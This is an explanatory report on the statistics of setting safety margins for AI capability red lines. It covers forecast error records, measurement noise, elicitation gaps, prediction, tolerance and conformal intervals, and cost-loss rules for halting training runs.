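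A new training method can cause such a break. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests a forecast that starts in October 2024, a date chosen because it was close to the worst possible, and notes that every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to earlier kinds of model and warned that progress might be faster than they predicted. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from the same change. This is good evidence that a new method can make many forecasts too low at once, but because all three sources reflect the same change, they are closer to one observation than three. AISI did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of another, faster trend.

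### Errors in the measurement

Any error in measuring a model's score becomes part of the recorded forecast error. Suppose a test has 100 tasks drawn at random from a much larger pool, and a model could solve 65% of the pool. Its score will vary from one such test to another with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, almost as much as the total error in the running example. With only six tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 20 points. If a developer gives every model the same tasks, much of this error will be common to all the scores and won't appear in the developer's forecast record. The scores may still overstate or understate the ability the test is meant to measure.

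Testers who want a more precise result need more tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. METR has each system attempt each task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that a system succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Once a model has failed a task twice, a third attempt is unlikely to add much information.

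Long tasks are expensive to build and time, and tests tend to have too few of them just as models become dangerous. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, a 6.5-fold range. At a doubling time of about four months, which AISI calculates from METR's results, that interval covers roughly 11 months of progress. A developer with a red line at 40 hours could not have ruled out a crossing from this measurement, even though the central estimate was less than half that. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

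With an interval this wide, it is hard to tell whether a forecast was right. Before METR published its result, Donahue (2026) predicted in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* that the horizon would be about 16 hours. The forecast appears to match METR's result, but if the true horizon was 55 hours, it was too low by a factor of 3.4, and if the true horizon was 8.5 hours, it was nearly twice the true value. A developer that recorded Donahue's error as zero would be treating the measurement as far more precise than it was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article, estimated 87 hours for the same model, which is above METR's whole interval.

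Capability measurements can be more precise for frontier models than for weaker ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which the median standard error falls from 0.187 for the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 for the strongest fifth, mainly because companies and public leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. This suggests that a developer could reduce measurement error by combining several tests, provided they all measure the ability behind its red line, since a precise score for general ability would not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

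The statistical analysis can add errors that the published intervals leave out. METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which moved some horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The largest changes were for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so growth from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A fixed buffer of a tenfold increase in time horizon would therefore give much less protection in the lower range than in the higher one.

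Changes to a test can also make its earlier and later results hard to compare. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared METR's results for seven models on an older and a newer set of tasks. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Growth by a factor of 8 on the old set would therefore appear as a factor of about 12 on the new one, so a forecast made before the switch could look too low even if the models had improved exactly as expected. With only seven models, the 95% interval for the 1.2 figure runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

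A buffer stated in compute, such as Anthropic's former sixfold one, is hard for outsiders to check. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's records, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

### What the forecast record leaves out

The elicitation gap can be larger than all the random errors. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with deliberately simple software around the model, and it solved about 33% of the problems. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%, about 29 points more. Part of that gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the best systems often use prompts written for one benchmark. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the researchers forecast January 2026 scores of 55% with simple software and 66% with the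 best available. That 11-point gap still exceeds a 10-point buffer, and the researchers thought the gap was small mainly because few people had yet tried to raise Cybench scores.

In other cases the gap is close to zero. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, reports that METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found no significant difference from its usual set-up. METR chooses and adjusts its software on a separate set of practice tasks before the main test, which may explain the small gap. Because the gap depends on how hard the testers have tried, a developer can't just use a figure from someone else's test.

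A record of forecasts won't reveal this gap if the testers use the same weak set-up every time. Suppose the forecast is 60 and the model scores 61, but with better tools it would score 72. The developer records an error of +1 and concludes that its forecasts are accurate, although the model is already past the red line of 70.

AISI accepts a known gap of this kind to compare models over time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that results would probably keep improving with more. The best set-up for tracking a trend therefore understates how close a model is to a red line, and a developer may need a different one to decide whether the model has crossed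 it.

A model can also improve after the test. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This is one model on one exercise, so it shows the direction of the error better than its size. The 29-point gap on SWE-bench Verified may be a second example, since others built the stronger system around a model that Anthropic had already released. Errors of this kind tend to underestimate capability because developers and users keep the changes that make a model more capable and drop those that don't.

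### How little of the evidence concerns dangerous capabilities

The backtests by Pimpale, Zhang and their colleagues used the same six tests of general ability. The tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined include reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for Cybench but did not backtest their method on it. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. None of these studies measures the error of a forecast about biological or chemical weapons.

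AISI's cyber tests come closest to measuring a capability that a red line might describe, and the trend underestimated how capable models would be on them. AISI could not measure the error precisely because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. A developer with a biological red line has even less evidence, and must use error figures from tests of other abilities until it has a record of its own.

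## How is a record of errors turned into a margin?

If a developer's eight past forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer needs a buffer of about 10 points to keep the chance of a miss at 5%, or about 16 points to keep it at 1%. Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that the next model resembles the last eight. Without the bell-curve assumption, eight errors are too few to support either figure. Any allowance for the elicitation gap would add to the buffer.

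### When the developer knows the spread

Among forecasts that raise no alert, one just under the alert level is the riskiest, because a smaller error would cause a miss than for any lower forecast. Its chance of a miss is the chance that the error is at least as large as the buffer.

Suppose the developer knows that its errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of exactly 5. It chooses the chance of a miss it will accept, based on how bad a miss and a false alarm would each be. It then looks up z, the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with that probability. For 5%, z is 1.645, and for 1% it is 2.326.

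buffer = z × standard deviation

This gives a margin of 8.2 points for a 5% chance of a miss and 11.6 points for a 1% chance, so the alert level would be 61.8 or 58.4, respectively.

The 5% miss rate applies only to a forecast right at the alert level. For a model forecast at 57 to reach the red line, the forecast would have to be 13 points too low, or 2.6 standard deviations, which happens about once in 200 forecasts. The overall miss rate should therefore be well below 5%, unless forecasts cluster just under the alert level. They might, because a developer that wants to avoid a halt has a reason to plan models that fall slightly below that level.

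Cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% adds only 3.4 points to the margin, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. If large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, the 1% margin is more likely than the 5% margin to be too small.

### When eight errors are all there is

In practice the developer doesn't know the true spread, only an estimate of 5 points calculated from eight errors. Even if the true spread were 5, eight errors could easily have produced an estimate of 3.5 or 6.5. A prediction interval accounts for this uncertainty by giving a range that should contain the next result with a stated probability.

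The next error will differ from the average of the past eight for two reasons. Individual errors vary around the true mean with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ², and the average of eight errors varies around it with a variance of σ²/8. Variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/8) and a standard deviation of 1.06σ. The developer doesn't know σ, so it uses its estimate, s, and replaces z with a larger multiplier, t, from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve when the sample is small.

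buffer = average error + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For eight errors, t is 1.895 at 5% and 2.998 at 1%. The average error is zero, so the buffers are 10.0 and 15.9 points. *Prediction Limits*, a manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a more general version for the average of several new results. If the developer used z instead, the chance of a miss would be about 8% rather than 5% with the 8.2-point buffer, and about 3% rather than 1% with the 11.6-point buffer.

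The buffer must cover the error in a single forecast. A common mistake is to set it from a confidence interval for the average error, which is for judging whether forecasts are too low on the whole. The upper limit of that interval here is t × s/√n, or 3.3 points, and a buffer of that size would fail about a quarter of the time for a forecast at the alert level. More data would make the mistake worse. With 800 past forecasts, the limit would shrink to 0.3 points because the developer would know the average almost exactly, but single errors would vary as widely as before, and nearly half would exceed the buffer.

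More data doesn't remove the dependence on the bell curve either. The average of a large sample roughly follows a bell curve even when the individual results do not. WPI, a university in Massachusetts, warns in its course notes that this keeps a confidence interval for an average valid, but not a prediction interval for one future result. NIST considers the prediction formula fairly robust to other distributions unless the old or new sample is small, or the distribution is far from a bell curve. When a developer forecasts one model from eight errors, both samples are small.

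### Allowing for an unlucky record

The 5% chance of a miss is an average over all the records of eight errors that the developer might have had. In some of those records, the errors happen to vary unusually little, so the developer calculates a small s and sets a narrow buffer, with no way of noticing. For about a third of possible records, the prediction formula gives a buffer whose true chance of a miss is above 5%.

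A tolerance bound guards against this. It is a limit that covers at least a stated share of all future results, with a stated confidence. The developer could require 95% confidence that the buffer covers at least 95% of errors. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) gives the exact multiplier for a one-sided bound, based on the noncentral t distribution. For eight errors the multiplier is about 3.19, so the buffer is 15.9 points. Covering 99% of errors with the same confidence takes 21.8 points.

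The extra cost of a small sample falls quickly as the record grows. If the standard deviation stays at 5 points, the buffers are:

| Past errors | 5% miss chance (prediction) | 1% miss chance (prediction) | 95% of errors covered, with 95% confidence (tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Very many | 8.2 | 11.6 | 8.2 |

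The tolerance multiplier for five errors, 4.202, comes from the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1*, and the multipliers for 10 and 20 errors come from Young. Two of the buffers for eight errors are both 15.9 by coincidence.

Increasing the record from five errors to ten shrinks the tolerance buffer by 6.4 points, while increasing it from ten to twenty shrinks it by only 2.6 more. A developer with few past forecasts therefore gains a lot from also recording forecasts for its smaller models, provided the errors are similar to those for large models.

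The prediction interval is reasonable if the developer recalculates the buffer after every model, because an unlucky record then affects only a few decisions. The tolerance bound is safer if the developer writes one number into a policy and keeps it for years, since a buffer that is too narrow will be too narrow for every model.

### Ranking errors instead of assuming a bell curve

Conformal prediction doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as a way to measure the uncertainty of predictions while assuming nothing about the forecasting model and very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

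The method uses the ranks of past errors. Suppose the eight errors, from smallest to largest, were −8, −4, −3, −1, +1, +3, +5 and +7. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is 5.0. If nothing sets the next error apart from these, it is equally likely to take any of the nine places in the new ranking, so it has a one in nine chance of being the largest. A buffer of 7 points, equal to the largest past error, therefore has at most an 11% chance of being too small.

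In general, the next error exceeds the largest of n past errors with a probability of 1/(n + 1). The developer needs 19 past errors to bring this down to 5%, and 99 to bring it down to 1%. With a long enough record, the developer can use an error smaller than the largest. To find which one, it multiplies n + 1 by the coverage it wants, rounds up, and takes the error at that position, counting from the smallest. With 39 errors and 95% coverage, that is the 38th, or the second largest. With eight errors, the same calculation gives position nine, which doesn't exist, so the method can't provide a finite buffer at 95%.

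A developer that forecasts four large models a year would need almost five years to collect 19 errors and 25 years to collect 99. It could reach 19 sooner by pooling forecasts made at different distances, but a 6-point error two months ahead isn't comparable to one a year ahead. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026), which covers predictions about nuclear fusion experiments, describes a method that divides each error by its expected size before ranking. For example, an error of +6 would count as 2 if the developer expected errors of about 3 points at that distance, and as 0.75 if it expected 8. The developer ranks these ratios, picks the one it needs, and multiplies it by the expected size of the new forecast's error. A ratio of 1.5 and an expected size of 6 points would give a 9-point buffer.

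Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all forecasts. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee it separately for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution. A buffer with 95% coverage overall might cover 99% of errors for small models and only 80% for the largest ones, which are the most likely to reach a red line.

### When the next model is unlike the last eight

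The ranking argument works only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. If the developer shuffled the new error in with its eight past errors, nobody should be able to pick it out better than by chance.

AI progress makes this assumption less reliable. After a change such as the arrival of reasoning models, errors are more likely to be positive than before, and a developer's largest model so far is outside the range of models from which the developer collected its errors. The bell-curve formulas have the same weakness. ASTM, an international standards organisation, explains that a prediction interval assumes the future sample comes from the same process, under the same conditions, as the earlier data.

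*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) partly fixes this by weighting past errors, so that a forecaster can count recent ones more than old ones. The paper proves that coverage then falls less when conditions drift. But errors with low weights also count less towards the minimum record. For 95% coverage, the weights must add up to at least 19. If an error loses half its weight after every four forecasts, the total can never exceed about 6, however long the record. A developer could give old errors more weight, but it would then have to trust them more.

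*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) puts a limit on how much coverage drift can cost. In its method, the forecaster scores each result using only the data that came before it, much as a developer does when it forecasts one model after another. If α is the target miss rate, coverage is at least

1 − 2α − 2 × (average distance between the past distributions and the new one)

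The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With α at 5% and no drift, the formula guarantees 90% coverage. An average distance of 0.1 lowers the guarantee to 70%.

Suppose a new training method makes every forecast 5 points lower relative to the result than before, a shift of one standard deviation. The distance between the old and new bell curves is 0.38, and the guarantee drops to 13%. The actual effect would be smaller, because the theorem has to allow for much worse changes than a simple shift. An 8.2-point buffer would miss 26% of the time at the alert level. That is still five times the intended rate, and the developer would learn of the shift only after models had started to beat their forecasts.

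### The margins compared

These are the buffers for the running example, with eight past errors and a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Method | 5% level | 1% level | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, true spread known | 8.2 points | 11.6 points | The stated miss chance for a forecast at the alert level, if the developer really knows the spread |
| Prediction interval | 10.0 points | 15.9 points | The stated miss chance averaged over all possible records, if errors follow a bell curve |
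| Tolerance bound | 15.9 points | 21.8 points | 95% confidence that the true miss chance is no higher than stated, if errors follow a bell curve |
| Conformal prediction | None (needs 19 errors) | None (needs 99 errors) | The stated miss chance averaged over all possible records, for errors of any shape, if they are exchangeable |

All four guarantees fail if the next error comes from a different distribution. For a developer with eight recorded errors, the normal margin is too small because it treats an estimate as a known value. Ten points is a better starting figure for a 5% chance of a miss, although it depends on the errors following a bell curve, which eight errors are too few to confirm.

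### Adding errors the record leaves out

The developer's record of errors already includes the scatter between models, uncertainty in the trend and some measurement error, so the developer shouldn't count those again when setting the margin. The developer may still have to add errors that the record doesn't contain.

If the errors are random and independent, their variances add, so the developer squares each standard deviation, sums the squares and takes the square root. Standard deviations of 4 and 3 points combine to 5 rather than 7, because independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the total is 7. In general, the total is √(a² + b² + 2rab), where a and b are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between the errors. A new training method could make the trend forecast too low and also leave testers less practised at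 drawing out the model's abilities, so treating those two errors as independent would make the buffer too narrow.

If an error usually makes a model look less capable than it is, the developer should add the error's typical size to the buffer in full. Suppose the red line refers to what a model can do, and testers typically draw out 4 points less than that. With a known spread of 5, the buffer should be 8.2 + 4 = 12.2 points. If the developer instead treated the 4 points as one more random error, the combined spread would be √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 and the buffer would be 10.5 points. The true miss chance would then be nearly 10% instead of 5%. The 11-point elicitation gap that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for Cybench would raise the buffer to 19.2 points, more than half of it for elicitation.

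The developer will rarely know such a gap exactly. It can add its best estimate in full and put the uncertainty in that estimate under the square root with the other random errors. Suppose the developer in the running example moves to a shorter test, which adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and estimates the elicitation gap at 4 points, give or take 2. For a 5% miss chance, the buffer is:

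4 + 1.895 × √(5.3² + 3² + 2²) = 16.2 points

The 5.3 is the original standard deviation of 5 multiplied by √(1 + 1/8). Applying the t multiplier to the whole sum is slightly cautious if the developer knows the added parts better than it knows its forecast errors. The alert level would be 53.8, compared with 60.0 for forecast error alone.

The prediction formula also includes the average of the past errors, which estimates any consistent error in one direction. The buffer would be 2 points larger if the eight errors had averaged +2, and 2 points smaller if they had averaged −2. A cautious developer might not accept the smaller buffer, because an average of eight errors with this spread has a standard error of 1.8 points, so −2 could easily be chance.

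### Scores near the ends of the scale

A score can't go above 100, so if the forecast is 95, the actual score can be 8 points lower but not 8 points higher. Errors near either end of the scale are therefore smaller and lopsided, and a margin calculated from forecasts in the middle of the range doesn't apply there.

The usual solution is to calculate on a different scale. NIST's method is to transform the data to bring them closer to a bell curve, compute the limits, and transform the limits back. For a percentage score, the developer can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A score of 50 becomes 0, 70 becomes 0.85, and 95 becomes 2.94. The log-odds scale has no upper or lower limit, so the margin can't push a score past 100.

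A standard deviation of 5 points around a score of 65 is about 0.22 in log-odds, and the 5% margin with a known spread is 0.36. Subtracting 0.36 from a red line at 70 and converting back gives an alert level of 61.9, almost the same as before. For a red line at 95, the same margin puts the alert level at 93.0, a buffer of only 2 points. Those 2 points are a large gain, because the model must eliminate more than a quarter of its remaining failures to get from 93 to 95.

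The right width for the buffer near the top of a test's scoring range depends on the statistical model. If the spread is constant on a log-odds scale, a standard deviation of 5 points at a score of 50 shrinks to about 1 point at 95. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. In that model, the same standard deviation shrinks only to 2.2 points. A developer with no past results near 95 can't tell which model is right, and would do better to define its red line on a harder test where the dangerous score falls in the middle of the range.

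The bottom of the scale may not be zero either. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses scores about 25%, and Cai and colleagues set the floor there. Time horizons have no upper limit and grow by multiples, so the developer should take logarithms of them and express the buffer as a factor.

### Prediction intervals for scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from resources such as its size and training data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier extrapolation methods for giving no measure of uncertainty. It uses a neural network to produce a spread of plausible curves from a few small-scale results. The spread depends partly on the kinds of curve the method's designers considered plausible beforehand, so it could miss a break in the trend of a kind they left out.

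Pimpale and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their trends by resampling. Bryant and Liu (2026) explain in *Practical Scaling Laws* that an interval made this way is too narrow for predicting a new model's result, because it describes the uncertainty of the fitted curve but not the scatter of new results around it. The interval also shrinks as the data grow, like the confidence interval for an average.

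Bryant and Liu use conformal prediction instead, and they collect errors by imitating the extrapolation they want to make. They sort past training runs by the quantity they want to extrapolate along, such as compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40%, and record its errors on the runs above. They then move the cutoff up by 5% and repeat until it passes 85%. A developer could do the same with its own small models and obtain far more than eight errors. But the largest runs are reused after every cut, so 100 errors collected this way hold less information than errors from 100 separate runs. Bryant and Liu's curves predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its data, and hold only for a fixed training recipe. The developer would need to convert loss into a score on a dangerous-capability test and account for that conversion's error in the margin.

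Other methods predict test scores directly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a forecaster that uses the first 20% of a training run's checkpoints to predict the model's accuracy at the rest, which would suit a developer updating its forecast during training. The highest limit the paper reports is one that results should exceed 10% of the time. In the running example, with a known spread, that limit would give a 6.4-point margin, so a developer aiming for 5% or 1% would need a higher limit. Zhang and colleagues forecast the 98% boundary itself, so a developer could compare it with the red line without calculating a separate margin.

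Cai and colleagues tested their intervals on public leaderboard scores from 285 models on 12 benchmarks. They withheld models such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and predicted their scores, and nearly all the 95% intervals contained the real result. Most intervals were narrow, but those for a test of graduate-level science questions and a test of multi-step reasoning were much wider, because scores on these two did not rise cleanly with model size. The width came mainly from scatter between models rather than uncertainty in the fitted parameters, so adding more old models to the data would narrow the intervals only slightly. The data used to fit the predictions also included smaller models from the same families as the withheld ones. The developer of the first model in a new family would not have such data and should expect a wider interval.

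## How should a missed crossing be weighed against a false alarm?

To minimize its average losses, a developer should halt a training run when the chance of crossing the red line exceeds the loss from halting divided by the loss from an unprotected crossing. If an unprotected crossing would cause 100 times the loss of a halt, the developer should halt at a 1% chance. That takes a buffer of 11.6 points when forecast errors have a known standard deviation of 5 points. With a trigger this low, most halts turn out to be unnecessary. The main alternative is to cap the chance of a missed crossing first, regardless of the loss from halting.

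### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. A council that grits its roads pays for the grit whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't grit them, it pays nothing on a mild night but a great deal on an icy one. A developer deciding whether to halt a training run has the same kind of choice, where H is the cost of halting and L is the loss from an unprotected crossing:

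| | The model would reach the red line | The model would stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | H | H |
| **Continue** | L | 0 |

If the chance of a crossing is p, continuing costs p × L on average, while halting always costs H. Halting is cheaper when p × L is greater than H, so the rule is:

halt if p > H/L

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost ratios that researchers have estimated for weather decisions. They include 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries. People making any of these decisions should act even on forecasts of bad weather that will probably turn out to be wrong.

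As a made-up example, suppose a halt costs an AI developer $50 million and an unprotected crossing costs $5 billion. The ratio is then 0.01. The cost of a crossing, L, is an average, because not every crossing leads to a disaster. If one unprotected crossing in a thousand caused $5 trillion of harm and the rest caused none, L would be $5 billion.

Halting may not prevent the whole loss, for example because another developer soon trains a similar model. Richardson shows that the cost of a precaution should then be divided by only the part of the loss it prevents. If halting prevented half of the $5 billion loss, the ratio would rise to 0.02, and the developer should halt only if the chance is at least 2%.

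For losses that are hard to state in money, Richardson describes a method that asks decision-makers to compare outcomes instead. The best outcome, in which the developer continues and nothing goes wrong, scores 1. The worst, an unprotected crossing, scores 0. The decision-makers then say at what chance of the worst outcome they would be equally willing to halt or continue. If they answer 0.5%, a halt scores 0.995 and the trigger is 0.5%. People who are averse to risk will name a lower chance than the money alone would justify.

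### From the cost ratio to a buffer

The buffer should be wide enough that a forecast exactly at the alert level has a chance of crossing equal to H/L. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, this gives:

buffer = z(1 − H/L) × standard deviation

Here z(1 − H/L) is the same multiplier as before, for a miss chance of H/L. For the developer with a red line at 70 and a known standard deviation of 5 points, the buffers are:

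| Cost ratio (H/L) | Loss compared with the cost of halting | Buffer | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0 points | 70.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 8.2 points | 61.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 11.6 points | 58.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 15.5 points | 54.5 |

The same calculation works in reverse. A developer can start with a forecast and ask how large the loss would have to be to justify a halt:

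| Forecast | Points below the red line | Chance of crossing | Halt if the loss is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 50% | 2 times the cost |
| 65 | 5 | 16% | 6 times the cost |
| 60 | 10 | 2.3% | 44 times the cost |
| 55 | 15 | 0.13% | 740 times the cost |

This version may be easier to discuss in a meeting. Few executives could say exactly how much harm a crossing would do, but many could say whether it would be more than 44 times as bad as a halt.

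The cost ratio also settles which alert level was best in the earlier example of 400 training runs, with 100 each at forecasts of 57, 62, 67 and 72. Every alert costs one halt, and every miss costs L. The expected totals, measured in halts, are:

| Alert level | H/L = 0.5 | H/L = 0.05 | H/L = 0.01 | H/L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | **167** | 767 | 3,437 | 33,471 |
| 65 | 212 | 319 | 795 | 6,146 |
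| 60 | 301 | **309** | **347** | 766 |
| 55 | 400 | 400 | 400 | **400** |

Moving the alert level from 65 to 60 added about 17 false alarms for each miss prevented. At a ratio of 0.5, a miss is only as bad as two halts, so the change does more harm than good. At a ratio of 0.01, a miss is as bad as 100 halts, and the change is equivalent to avoiding 448 halts.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so a developer with only eight past errors should use the prediction formula instead. For a cost ratio of 0.01, that formula gives a buffer of 15.9 points.

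### Why a good alert is usually false

If a developer with a 1% trigger halts 100 runs whose forecasts are exactly at the alert level, one would have crossed the red line and the other 99 halts are false alarms. These false alarms aren't evidence that the alert level is too low. The 100 halts cause a total loss of 100H and prevent a loss of 100H, so the developer breaks even, as it should at the edge of a correctly set threshold.

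Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same arithmetic to Aesop's fable. In their example, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, while a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The cost ratio is $60/$600, or 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. Even if he judged the odds perfectly, as many as 90% of his warnings could be false.

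False alarms usually make up a smaller share of all alerts than of alerts right at the alert level, because some forecasts are well above that level. In the 400-run example, an alert level of 58.4 produces about 300 alerts, of which about two-thirds are false. A developer checking its threshold should therefore group its alerts by forecast probability. If models with a forecast 5% chance of crossing do cross about 5% of the time, the forecasts are sound however many alerts were false. With a handful of alerts a year, a developer would need a long time to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance this way.

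Frequent false alarms can still do damage if people stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled users who comply less often as the warning threshold falls. The best threshold was about 58% when they assumed that the compliance rate equalled the threshold, that forecast probabilities were spread evenly and that precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

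A developer shouldn't copy the 58% trigger, which would leave no buffer because it would allow forecasts slightly above the red line. The Met Office can't order the public to take shelter, but a developer can decide in advance that an alert will halt a run, so compliance doesn't depend on how staff feel about the last false alarm. The problem returns if managers can raise the alert level after each false alarm. Even in Roulston and Smith's model, allowing for poor compliance reduced average costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts of the event were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms.

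### How accurately must a developer know the loss?

Estimates of L may differ by a factor of ten or more, but this changes the buffer only modestly because the tail of a bell curve is so thin. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 times the loss from halting widens the buffer from 11.6 to 15.5 points. The next tenfold increase adds 3.1 points, and the one after that 2.7.

An error in the standard deviation matters more than an error in L. The best method that Pimpale and colleagues tested had a typical error of 8.2 points. If that is the true standard deviation, the buffer for a cost ratio of 0.01 grows from 11.6 to 19.1 points, about twice the effect of underestimating L tenfold. A developer with a limited research budget would probably do better to improve its record of forecasts than to refine its estimate of the harm.

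This reassurance is weaker for a developer with only eight past errors. Its buffer is 10.0 points at a ratio of 0.05, 15.9 at 0.01 and 25.4 at 0.001, so the last tenfold increase in L adds 9.5 points. Real errors may have even fatter tails than the t distribution behind these figures. A rough estimate of L is enough when the developer knows its errors well, or when the cost ratio is fairly high.

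The size of the buffer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a crossing would cost society $5 billion but the company only $500 million, in damages and lost business. If a halt costs $50 million, the company's ratio is 0.1, which gives a buffer of 6.4 points, while society's ratio is 0.01, which gives 11.6. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits for risks of this kind.

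### When a larger error does more harm

Under the cost-loss rule, every crossing is equally bad, whether the model reaches 71 or 90. Economists have studied asymmetric loss functions, in which the loss depends on both the size and the direction of the forecast error. Using one here leads to a deliberately high forecast, which the developer can compare directly with the red line.

The simplest kind is lin-lin loss, short for "linear-linear". Each point by which the forecast is too low adds a loss of a, and each point by which it is too high adds a loss of b. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the loss by a per point if the result is above it and increases the loss by b per point if the result is below it. These effects balance at the best forecast, where the result has a probability of a/(a + b) of falling at or below the forecast. If the loss per point is 99 times as large for underestimates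 as for overestimates, the developer should forecast the score that the model has a 99% chance of not exceeding. With a standard deviation of 5, that is 11.6 points above the central estimate, the same margin as for a cost ratio of 0.01. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, point out that the a/(a + b) rule doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve.

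LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential", suits harm that grows steeply with the size of the underestimate:

loss = c × (exp(a × error) − a × error − 1)

The constant c sets the scale and doesn't affect the best forecast. If a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially for positive errors (underestimates) and almost linearly for negative ones (overestimates). With a at 0.5 per point, the loss from a 10-point underestimate is about 36 times the loss from a 10-point overestimate. If errors are normally distributed, the best forecast is the central estimate plus a × variance/2. For the running example, this adds 0.5 × 25/2, or 6.25 points.

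If the standard deviation doubles to 10 points, the lin-lin margin doubles, while the LINEX margin quadruples to 25 points. LINEX also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If they follow Student's t distribution instead, the average LINEX loss is infinite whatever the forecast, because the loss from large errors rises faster than their probability falls. A developer would need good evidence on how quickly harm grows with capability before relying on LINEX, whereas lin-lin loss requires only the ratio of the penalties for the two kinds of error.

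Christoffersen and Diebold show that, under either function, the best margin changes whenever the uncertainty does. If the standard deviation is 3 points for forecasts made two months ahead and 8 points for those made a year ahead, the 1% buffers are 7.0 and 18.6 points. A single buffer based on the average would be too wide for the two-month forecasts and too narrow for the one-year forecasts.

A forecast with the margin built in will be too high on average. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, argues that this does not show that the forecaster is irrational. He discusses a review in which almost all economic forecasters had underestimated inflation. It was impossible to tell from their errors alone whether they had made mistakes, lived through an unusual period or biased their forecasts on purpose.

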